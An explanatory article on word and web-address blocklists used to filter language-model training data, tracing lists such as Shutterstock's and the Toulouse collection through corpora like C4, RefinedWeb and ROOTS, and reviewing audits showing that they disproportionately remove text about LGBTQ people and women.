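# Word blocklists in language models: who writes them and what they remove

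## What is a blocklist, and why can one word remove a whole page?

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or web addresses. When software finds one of them in a text, it discards or blocks that text. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use blocklists before training to keep certain pages out of the text a model learns from. After release, developers can also use blocklists to stop a user's prompt or the model's answer. Most lists target pornography, slurs and abuse. But the software only matches strings of letters, so it also discards medical advice, court reports and old newspapers that happen to contain a listed word. This loss is called collateral removal.

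### From a web crawl to training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name updates about once a month. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed data (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Little of this data is prose. In the August crawl, the raw pages took up 84.78 tebibytes after compression, and the text extracted from them took up 5.84, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

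Much of the extracted text is still useless for training, such as menus, error messages, cookie notices and paragraphs repeated across many sites. Some of it is hateful or obscene, and developers worry that a model trained on it will reproduce it. That concern motivates *Towards Safer Pretraining*, an analysis of harmful content in web-scale corpora. So developers run the crawl through a chain of filters. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain. Its software extracts the text, rejects pages from banned addresses, and sets aside pages that are not in English. It then rejects pages that are too short, too repetitive or have too few common words, deletes junk lines from the remaining pages, removes duplicates, and scores each page for quality. Developers count text in tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks. In one sample of the crawl, the filters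 cut 425 billion tokens to 38 billion before the software removed any duplicates. The English-only rule alone removed about 81% of the starting tokens.

A word blocklist can remove far fewer documents than a length filter, but unlike a length filter, it affects some subjects more than others. For the recent open model *Olmo 3* (2025), filters on banned words in web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool, while length filters removed 103.4 billion, or 40%.

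### Where a list can act

Developers can apply a blocklist as early as the web address, rejecting a whole site without reading its text. Penedo and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, banned about 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them adult sites, and then checked the remaining addresses against word lists of differing severity. They rejected an address if it contained a word such as "groupsex" anywhere, even inside a longer word, "porn" as a whole word, or at least two milder words such as "webcam".

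Penedo and colleagues did not filter pages by the words they contain, because they judged that doing so removes too much legal and medical text. Address lists also make mistakes, and each one is large because a single entry covers a whole site. Their ban list matched 6.04 million of 832 million pages, or 0.73%. Fewer than 100 domains were listed wrongly, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but they accounted for a significant share of the matched pages. Penedo and colleagues found these errors by inspecting every entry with more than 4,000 matches, so small sites went unchecked. Other developers still use the same public collection of addresses. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents ELMOD, a German-first model for phones, uses it to exclude adult pages, advertising, malware and fake news.

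A list can also act on the text itself. A match can remove the whole document, a line or sentence, or, rarely, just the word. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) replaces each word on a British regulator's list of discriminatory terms with a placeholder in PG-19, its collection of Project Gutenberg books, and keeps the rest of each book.

Once a model is in service, a blocklist can screen prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. A false match at this stage disrupts one exchange but does not change what the model has learned.

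Developers combine blocklists with trained models that do related jobs. A toxicity classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, and scores how hateful, obscene or abusive a text is. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia or educational pages, so it may remove a polite page that doesn't resemble the reference. A guardrail, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate model that checks prompts or answers while a language model is in use. One developer may use several of these, as in the pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which blocks malicious domains, filters for quality, and uses a dedicated classifier for sensitive content.

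Cruder tools remain in use alongside better ones partly because they require less computation and preparation. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to sort 100 billion tokens with a small classifier that looks at words and short word sequences, and 1,290 minutes with a modest neural network that takes context into account. Unlike either classifier, a word list needs no training examples.

### The C4 rule

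The best-documented word filter is the one used for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 at Google from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). According to *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, an essay from Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, the team could not use Google's private scrape of the web and had to work with Common Crawl, which contained pornography and abuse. To filter these out, they used an existing list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", also called the Shutterstock list, which began as a filter for search suggestions.

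Their rule was to remove "any page that contained any word" on the blocklist. The rule has no threshold and treats every listed word the same, so one listed word is enough to remove a ten-thousand-word article.

Removing a whole page for one word was a choice, as other rules in C4 show. Many pages carried a notice asking the reader to enable Javascript, and the team deleted only the line containing the word "Javascript" from those. But they dropped any page with a curly bracket, because the character usually indicates computer code. A single bracket therefore removes a long essay, just as a single obscenity does.

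The code that came with Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models and datasets) checks each page line by line. It skips lines that do not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark, so a listed word in a menu or an unpunctuated headline does not get the page removed. In the remaining lines, it looks for a listed word with a non-letter on each side and discards the whole page as soon as it finds one. Read literally, the pattern requires a character before the word, so it misses a listed word at the very start of a line.

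In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 with and without the blocklist applied. The table below shows how much the rule removed. The first two rows are their figures, and the rest follows by subtraction and division.

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
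| With the list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Difference | 30 million (7.6%) | 42 billion (21%) | about 1,400 |

The list removed one in thirteen of C4's pages but more than a fifth of its text, because the removed pages were on average over three times as long as the kept ones. Rounding makes little difference to these figures. Hugging Face's exact counts give a loss of 28.6 million pages, or 7.3%, which would put the average removed page nearer 1,470 tokens. The difference between C4 with and without the list is a net figure, not an exact inventory of the blocked pages, because the software deletes duplicate lines after it applies the list. Switching the list off therefore changes which copy of a repeated line survives.

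### Why long pages go first

A rule that needs only one hit is harder on long texts, and a little probability shows by how much. Let *p* be the chance that any one word of a page is on the list, and let *n* be the number of words on the page. The chance that a given word is not on the list is 1 − *p*. If words occur independently of one another, the chance that none of the *n* words is on the list is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The page survives only in that case, so

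P(removed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

While *np* is small, the result is close to *np* itself, and a page twice as long runs nearly twice the risk. Take the average lengths from C4, treating a token as roughly a word:

| Chance that a word is listed | Page of 430 words | Page of 1,400 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 75% |

These values of *p* are illustrative, not measured. If every page had 500 tokens, the overall average, a *p* of about 1 in 6,300 would reproduce C4's loss of 7.6%. The lower row is closer to the situation of a writer whose subject or way of speaking makes listed words more likely. Even when only one word in a thousand is listed, a third of quite short pages are removed.

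Length alone could explain the whole gap between kept and removed pages. If *p* were small and the same everywhere, each page's risk would be proportional to its length, and removed pages would average μ(1 + *c*²) tokens, where μ is the average length of all pages and *c* is the standard deviation of length divided by that average. If μ is 500, removed pages average 1,400 tokens when *c* is about 1.3. That spread is plausible for the web, which has many short documents and a few enormous ones. It is equally possible that sexual pages are simply longer, and the published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

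The formula wrongly assumes that listed words occur independently. They cluster on some pages, such as pornographic ones, and may never appear on others, such as a page on tax law. For a given average *p*, clustering lowers the share of pages removed. Suppose half of all pages never use a listed word and the other half use them at a rate of 2 per 1,000 words. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the blocklist would remove 47% of 1,400-word pages instead of 75%. All the removed pages would come from the second half, which would lose 94% of its pages of that length.

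Developers can soften the rule by requiring more than one listed word. At *p* = 1 in 10,000, requiring two would lower the risk of removal for a 1,400-word page from 13% to about 0.9%. Developers can also use the share of listed words instead of the count, which removes most of the disadvantage for long pages. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM model, used a similar method to remove texts with a high ratio of words typical of pornographic spam.

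A developer can also remove individual lines and keep the rest of the page. Gowtham and colleagues compared a pipeline that included C4's word filter with a later version that dropped it and did more of its cleaning line by line. From the same slice of the crawl, the earlier version yielded 23.4 billion tokens and the later one 27.2 billion, 16% more. A small model trained on the later version averaged 45.45 across nine standard tests, against 44.24 for one trained on the earlier version. They also changed several other filters between the two versions and trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the list. The line rules delete cookie banners, menus, "follow us" prompts and similar text, but none of them targets obscene words. The final filtering stage relied on web addresses to filter out sexual content.

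### Matching without meaning

So far, *p* has been the chance of a listed word appearing, regardless of how it is used. In practice, many matches are harmless uses of the word.

Some words have more than one sense. Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals. The word list for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, includes "zak", which can be an insult but is also the everyday word for a bag or pocket, and "uilskuiken", which means a fool or, literally, an owl chick. A single match removed the whole document. Fietje's documentation acknowledges the ambiguity but defends the strictness because the project was giving further training to an existing model and wanted a high-quality selection, so wide coverage of bad words mattered more than keeping every good page. That is a fair defence for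 a small project with text to spare, but a weaker one for a corpus from which a model first learns a language.

Medical and legal pages often use words that are obscene in other contexts, or that only look suspicious. For example, "sex" is on the Shutterstock list, and it appears in any clinical study that reports the age and sex of its participants. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed from C4 and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with legal and political matters. This shows that the list removed a great deal besides pornography, though the remaining 69% is not an error rate, because a group that is not mainly about sex can still contain abusive pages.

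How offensive a slur is depends largely on who says it and to whom. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a word that others used against them, and Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found one such slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A blocklist matches only the word, so it can't take the speaker into account. It also can't distinguish abuse from an account of abuse. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators of independent social networks, contrasts calling someone a slur with recounting that a stranger in the street used it. A word filter would remove both, along with a history of the word or a guide for teachers on how to respond to it.

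The crudest false match occurs when the letters of a listed word appear inside another word. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name has an obscenity in its second to fifth letters. It turns up in any language. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, reports that among pages its quality filter had discarded, apparent hits for the gambling word "bet" were mostly spurious, as in "Betondan" ("from concrete"). Penedo and colleagues left "ass" off the list that they matched anywhere in a web address, because it would have caught "massachusetts".

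C4 avoids this fault because its code matches a listed word only when it stands alone, so Scunthorpe passes. However, an obscenity run together with another word also passes. Looser matching catches more disguised words but also more innocent ones, and no setting eliminates both errors. The larger problem is that people can be hateful or lewd in ordinary words, through innuendo for instance, which even perfect matching of every entry would miss. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build corpora from the web.

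## Who wrote the lists used to filter training data?

The word list behind C4 came from the stock image company Shutterstock, which had posted it on GitHub in March 2012. People also wrote most of the other lists in common use for other purposes, and corpus builders later adopted them. Some developers write their own lists to keep dangerous subjects and discussion of AI out of training data or, in GitHub's case, to block certain words in its coding assistant, Copilot. Some governments also specify what a list must cover.

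### A list for search suggestions

Shutterstock used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to filter autocomplete suggestions in its search box and its recommendations, according to the list's introduction. The company's staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the choice was subjective and varied between cultures, languages and places, and called the list their "best guess". They invited anyone to add words, particularly in languages other than English.

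An overlong list does little harm in a search box. If the software withholds a harmless suggestion, the user can still type the word. Losing a harmless page from a training corpus costs more, and this changes which words belong on the list. Let *q* be the share of a word's uses that are unwanted, *H* the cost of letting one unwanted use through, and *L* the cost of losing one harmless use. Listing the word is worthwhile only if *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means

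*q* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If an obscene suggestion is a hundred times as bad as a missing harmless one, a word belongs on the list when more than about 1% of its uses are unwanted, and "sex" easily qualifies. If losing a harmless page is as bad as keeping an unwanted one, the threshold rises to 50%, and "sex" probably has to come off. These ratios are illustrative, and developers could reasonably disagree about them. But one list can work well for both blocking suggestions and filtering pages only if nearly every word on it is unwanted most of the time.

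The English list had grown to 403 entries when *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) compared it with eleven other English lists of offensive words. The researchers found no account of how anyone had selected or checked the list's entries. Three of the other lists also lacked such an account, and experts had helped with only three of the twelve.

*GitHub / LDNOOBW / List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats*, a count by Ecosyste.ms from early 2025, shows that 72 people had proposed 99 changes to the list on GitHub and the maintainers had accepted 18. Proposals took almost two years to close on average. In the most recent year, people proposed eight changes and the maintainers accepted none. Another 23 threads raised problems or questions. The proposals and threads together drew only about 80 comments, so there was little public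 argument on GitHub about what belonged on the list. The count leaves out any edits that Shutterstock's staff made directly, and it does not show which words people disputed.

### How the list reached C4

Shutterstock made the list easy to reuse. The list's licence allows any use that credits the company, and programmers can install it with a single command. Some built it into profanity filters for websites. One company used it to keep offensive words out of polls and surveys. A tool for OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, uses it to flag profanity in the names of edited places. Tom Simonite reported in WIRED in 2021 that Slack, the workplace messaging service, had adopted it.

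Copies of the list also became outdated. One programmer noticed that a project had taken its word file from another project's profanity filter, which had copied an old version of Shutterstock's list. IFTAS still includes the list among its resources for moderators, who might use such lists to refuse a username or flag a post for human review.

No person reviewed the matches in C4. Raffel and colleagues described the list in one line among their cleaning rules. They found that models trained on an uncleaned version of C4 did worse, but that version dropped the rules together, so the comparison can't show whether the word list helped.

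Google then used the same repository for mC4, the multilingual version of C4 (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*). The repository has 28 lists, including separate ones for French and Canadian French, and one for Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. Google therefore relied on Shutterstock's guesses and volunteers' additions in languages where Shutterstock had openly asked for help.

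A German programmer later looked for a maintained alternative. In a forum post, *Where to place NLP swear words lists*, the programmer reported that Shutterstock's list and most of the others seemed abandoned. The programmer scraped the available lists, merged them and published the result as *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. It covers 75 languages and has nearly 13,000 English entries, 32 times as many as the original, partly because it includes many spellings people invented to get past filters.

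The programmer tried to remove inoffensive words, but asked native speakers to review the languages other than German. A separate file lists 51 doubtful words, with labels such as "medical", "religious" and "sexual orientation", so developers can leave them out of the filter. The programmer also recommends treating a match as one of several signs of poor quality, which is less strict than C4's rule. The page recorded 11 downloads in a month, so few people seem to have adopted this approach.

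### Hatebase and its refined version

Hatebase is an online collection of hate-speech terms contributed by internet users. Ramesh and colleagues counted 1,522 entries in it. Davidson, Warmsley, Macy and Weber (2017) later made a refined version from their own corpus of hate speech. They wanted to separate hate speech, which disparages a particular group, from language that is merely offensive. Shutterstock didn't need that distinction because it wanted to keep both kinds out of its suggestions.

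In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the refined Hatebase list and the Shutterstock list on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and kept the sentences that mentioned a person they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. They then flagged any sentence with a listed term. The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group of people, and the Hatebase list removed between 0.4% and 0.9%.

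The lists also differed in which entries matched most often. The top five on the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". On the refined Hatebase list they were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" may be men called Dick.

Hardly anyone asked to name a hateful expression would suggest "married to", so it more likely came from the refinement, as a phrase common in the hateful posts Davidson and colleagues had collected. If so, it may help identify hateful posts in that collection, but as a blocklist entry it removes ordinary biographies. Refining a list with data can therefore introduce false matches that a person reading the entries would catch at once.

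In their survey of 55 technical reports on language models and filtering methods, Stranisci and Hardmeier do not link Hatebase to any particular model. Hatebase's role in training real models is therefore much less clear than that of the Shutterstock list.

### A school filter from Toulouse

The 4.6 million banned domains in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* come from a University of Toulouse Capitole collection, often called UT1, that sorts web addresses by theme, such as adult sites, gambling or blogs. Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, according to Abadji and colleagues, and schools commonly use it to control which sites pupils can open. People submit addresses, and software finds more by searching the web and exploring sites already on the list.

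The Toulouse list gets far more upkeep than the Shutterstock list. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025), a study of services that stop computers from connecting to dangerous sites, includes the Toulouse malware list partly because its archive of past versions suggests careful and open curation. That is a good reason to trust it for network security but not for filtering training data, because a list can be accurate about which sites a school should block and still remove a great deal of useful text.

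Abadji and colleagues note that the adult list covers some sites, including several social networks, because their users may post sexual material. A school may reasonably block such a site entirely, but a corpus builder who does so also loses every harmless post on it. This probably explains some of the false positives that the RefinedWeb team found among blogging platforms. In their sample, a single blocklist entry could match as many as 79,000 pages.

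The RefinedWeb team chose ten of the Toulouse list's categories. The one for hate and racism had only 390 entries, so in practice the list removes pornography and does very little about hateful text.

The team wrote their own word lists for web addresses by reading through the data themselves and using ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, to find pages worth checking. They put "dick" among the milder words so that a single match would not remove a medical or legal page. Unusually, the people who wrote these lists had looked at the kind of text the lists would remove.

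FineWeb, a later corpus from Hugging Face, was also filtered with the Toulouse list. Other teams keep the matching pages and label them. Abadji and colleagues did this for OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus, so that users could decide what to remove. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus for minority languages, takes the same approach and gives the list's false positives as the main reason. A language with very little text online may lose a noticeable part of it when a filter wrongly drops one site.

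### Asking speakers of the language

The researchers who built the ROOTS corpus started with what the filter was for. They were part of BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that 62% of the corpus came from sources that participants had chosen and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, which is drawn from Common Crawl, where pornographic spam is common in many languages.

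For that second part, the team asked contributors to tailor the word list in their own language to pornographic spam and leave out general terms about sexuality. They also asked for high precision, meaning that most of the pages a list flagged should be spam, even if some spam got through. In the inequality above, this gives a large weight to losing a harmless page, the opposite of the priority implied by Shutterstock's question.

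Native speakers then used a visual tool to see what different cut-offs for the share of flagged words would remove, and chose one for their language. ROOTS covers 46 natural languages, but the team took text from OSCAR only in the 13 for which native speakers had supplied these settings. They published the code and the cut-offs.

The filters together removed anywhere from 5.2% of documents in Basque to 48.8% in Bengali. Those figures include documents removed by checks for repetition, odd characters and length, so they don't measure how well the word lists worked. In English, flagged words remained more common in the filtered crawl than in the sources participants had chosen, as one would expect from lists that favour precision.

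Speakers of a language can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as an everyday word with a rude second meaning, but they may not know how a minority group that shares their language uses a word. The instruction to target spam probably protected harmless pages as much as the choice of reviewers did, because it kept many words about sex and sexuality off the lists.

### What recent corpora still use

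Corpora and models from 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on lists of web addresses, as ELMOD does with the Toulouse list. Gowtham and colleagues dropped C4's word filter but reject any domain on the Toulouse list, which removed 0.26% of the text in one sample. They then check web addresses against three word lists modelled on RefinedWeb's, which together removed less than 0.1%. They seem to have changed one of RefinedWeb's rules. RefinedWeb's middle list, which includes "porn", matches only whole words, but Gowtham and colleagues describe their version as also matching inside longer words, which makes the Scunthorpe problem more likely.

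C4's kind of word filter was still used for Lucie, an open multilingual model. For part of its web text, the developers started from RedPajama, an open corpus whose pages come already labelled. According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), they removed pages that these labels linked to the Toulouse list and applied C4's filters, including the one for documents with toxic words. A developer can therefore apply both lists by choosing a setting, without reading either. Anyone who trains on C4 itself likewise uses data already filtered with the Shutterstock list.

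*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a different use. Its model answers a search by producing web addresses it has memorised, and the developers screened the table of possible addresses before releasing it. They used several Toulouse categories, a separate list of malicious addresses, and a check for e-mail addresses and passwords. The screening removed 5.3 million addresses, or 2.6%, mostly because of the adult list. In a test on searches for specific sites, it removed the right answer to 1.2% of searches and would lower the share that the model answered correctly at the first attempt from 59.6% to 58.7%. Some of the affected searches may have been for adult sites, which the screening was meant to remove.

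| Corpus or model | Year | List | What the developers do with a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 2019 | Shutterstock | Remove the page |
| mC4 | 2020 | Shutterstock, several languages | Remove the page |
| OSCAR 22.01 | 2022 | Toulouse | Label the page |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Toulouse, corrected | Remove the site |
| ROOTS | 2023 | Its own, by language | Remove pages with a high share of listed words |
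| FineWeb | 2024 | Toulouse | Remove the site |
| GlotCC | 2024 | Toulouse | Label the page |
| Lucie | 2025 | Toulouse and a C4-style word list | Remove the page, in part of the web text |
| FLUX | 2026 | Toulouse | Remove the site |
| ELMOD | 2026 | Toulouse | Remove the site |
| Octen-WebGR | 2026 | Toulouse | Remove the address from the model's possible answers |

Less is documented about the most widely used models. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta says it used "dirty word" counting to find adult sites that its domain lists had missed, and cites the C4 paper for the method. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta used the Shutterstock list. Counting also suggests a threshold, whereas C4 needed only one match. Stranisci and Hardmeier give a different account of Llama 3, in which the developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. They found no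 mention of any such filter in the technical reports for ten other models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear whether those developers use a blocklist.

### Upkeep and fitness for the job

Shutterstock and the schools that use the Toulouse list could tolerate false matches, because a missing suggestion or a blocked website is a minor inconvenience that people can see. But an author whose page is left out of a training corpus has no way of noticing. The refined Hatebase list came from research on classifying posts, where a phrase only has to be a helpful clue. None of these uses required anyone to ask how much harmless text a listed term would remove from a corpus of web pages.

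A list can be regularly maintained or openly written and still be poorly suited to filtering training data. Prigent updates the Toulouse list every week, but the RefinedWeb team had to remove blogging platforms from it by hand. Dozens of people proposed changes to the Shutterstock list, which is no longer updated, but they were contributing to a general collection of rude words, where "sex" is a sensible entry.

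It helped when developers checked a list's matches in the text they were about to remove. The RefinedWeb team did this for the entries with the most matches, and the ROOTS contributors did it when they set their cut-offs. Raffel and colleagues reported no such check for C4. Dodge and colleagues examined the removed pages two years later, after other developers had already trained models on the corpus.

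## How much text about LGBTQ people and women do the lists remove?

Two audits suggest that the Shutterstock list is more likely to remove text about LGBTQ people and women than text about other groups. In C4, it was more likely to remove pages that mention a sexual orientation than pages that mention a race or ethnicity. In a later sample of web sentences, it flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. However, much of the text in these comparisons is pornographic, and neither audit measured what share of the harmless text about each group a list removes.

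### Identity terms in the pages C4 lost

The removed pages that Dodge and colleagues sorted by topic covered sex, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. To find out which people the removed pages were about, they searched for 22 patterns, including "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal.

Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

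PMI = log [ P(mention and removed) / (P(mention) × P(removed)) ] = log [ P(removed | mention) / P(removed) ].

The second form, which is easier to read, divides the removal rate for pages that mention a term by the removal rate for all pages, then takes the logarithm. A PMI of zero means that the list removes pages with the term at the same rate as all pages. The list removed about 7.6% of C4's pages, so if it removed 30% of the pages with some term, the ratio would be about 4 and the PMI, using the natural logarithm, would be about 1.4.

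The terms most strongly linked to removal were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". The 22 patterns also covered transgender and non-binary people, but Dodge and colleagues do not name those patterns in this top group. That "heterosexual" is in the group suggests that the list catches discussion of sexuality in general, since people who use the word are usually writing about sexuality and a listed word is likely to be nearby.

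The comparison with race is uncertain because the patterns for "black" and "white" also match colours, and pages about paint or cars would pull the PMI of those terms towards zero. Dodge and colleagues avoided "Black" in a different experiment because it has many other uses. Long pages are also more likely to contain both any given identity term and a listed word, so most terms will show some link to removal even if they have nothing to do with it. The ranking of the terms by PMI is therefore more informative than the PMI of any one term.

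Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", apparently 50 for each word. They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore offensive or sexual, as the list intended. With only 50 pages per word, the harmless share could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

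These percentages describe only the removed pages, so they don't show how likely a harmless page about lesbians was to be removed. That also depends on the overall removal rate for "lesbian" pages. Dodge and colleagues plotted PMI values but did not report removal rates for individual terms. If the list removed 30 of every 100 "lesbian" pages and 22% of those were harmless, it removed 6.6 harmless pages. If all 70 surviving pages were harmless too, the list removed 6.6 of 76.6 harmless pages, or about 9%, which is not far above C4's overall loss of 7.6%. If it removed 60 of every 100, the same calculation gives 25%, and the published results are compatible with either figure.

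### The listed words behind the matches

The words "gay" and "lesbian" are not on the Shutterstock list. Ramesh and colleagues found that it contains none of the 87 neutral terms for gender and sexual minorities they checked, and five of the 28 pejorative ones. But a list from Carnegie Mellon University includes 16% of the neutral terms, and across the twelve lists in the comparison, "gay" and "queer" appear more often than some plain obscenities.

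So pages that mentioned lesbians or gay men must have matched on something else. *swearWords.json*, a file on GitHub that appears to be a copy of an earlier version of the list, has about 340 entries. They include "gay sex", "homoerotic", slurs for gay men, lesbians and transgender people, and the names of many sexual acts.

The entry "sex" alone could account for many of the harmless pages removed. C4's code treats a hyphen as the edge of a word, so "same-sex" matches the entry. A single use of "same-sex marriage" in a full sentence is enough to remove a news report or a court ruling. "Homosexual" does not match, because the letters "sex" are inside a longer word.

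The same file also suggests why pages about women are removed. It includes "vagina", "vulva", "clitoris" and "nipple", which appear in pages on gynaecology and breastfeeding, and "rape" and "rapist", which appear in reports of sexual violence and advice for survivors. It also lists words for male anatomy, but it has far more pornographic slang for women, such as "busty" and "hot chick", than for men.

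Lists of web addresses can remove LGBTQ writing even if it contains no blocked word. Abadji and colleagues found that OSCAR 22.01 had labelled 1,063 pages from tetu.com, the site of a French LGBTQ magazine, as adult because they matched the Toulouse list. Those pages were about 3.2% of all French documents with that label. OSCAR labels matching pages without removing them, but anyone who filters out pages with the adult label will remove the magazine's pages too.

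### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining filters and guardrails on the same text. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl for sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin. These sentences used a word for a gender or nationality, or named a person whose gender and country of birth the researchers could look up in Wikidata.

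The researchers ran four filters and three guardrails. The filters were the Shutterstock list, the refined Hatebase list, and two trained classifiers: the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, which its developers trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from a research project on safety testing. Each guardrail received one sentence at a time, as if a user had typed it. Qwen3Guard can label a sentence "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe. The researchers counted that label as unsafe, which raises its count of unsafe sentences.

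According to the paper, the group rates are based on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The table shows the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
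| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 18.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 |

Stranisci and colleagues found that the Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of the comparison groups. The other three filters flagged the groups at nearly the same rates, except that the Hatebase list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge also flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but these results support that only for some tools and groups.

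The Shutterstock list, which dates from 2012, agreed with two modern guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, more closely than Meta's Llama Guard 3 did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The list scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, and the list scored 0.25 with Llama Guard 3.

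The guardrails may react to rude words much as a list does, or the sentences may really be sexual, and the list and the guardrails both detect this. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations. For slurs, there is more direct evidence that guardrails react to the words themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3's verdicts with human judgements of whether a writer used a slur to insult someone or had reclaimed it. For two of the three slurs tested, the guardrail flagged reclaimed uses at high rates and put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same hazard categories.

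Stranisci and colleagues also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. The guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of people, which is much closer to what the filters are meant to catch. If MD-Judge was right about half of these, the four filters together missed nearly 1,500 abusive sentences.

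### What the group rates measure

The researchers calculated the 76.8% figure on sentences they had selected for being flagged, so the Shutterstock list would not necessarily remove three-quarters of all web text about transgender people. In the earlier benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, which included all sentences that named an identifiable person, flagged or not, the list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men.

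Selecting flagged sentences can also distort the comparison between groups. If a list flags more sentences about women to begin with, dividing by the number of flagged sentences hides part of that difference. In the benchmark, the rate for Western women was 1.8 times that for Western men, while in the audit the rate for women was 1.3 times that for men. The studies counted different kinds of mention, so these ratios needn't match.

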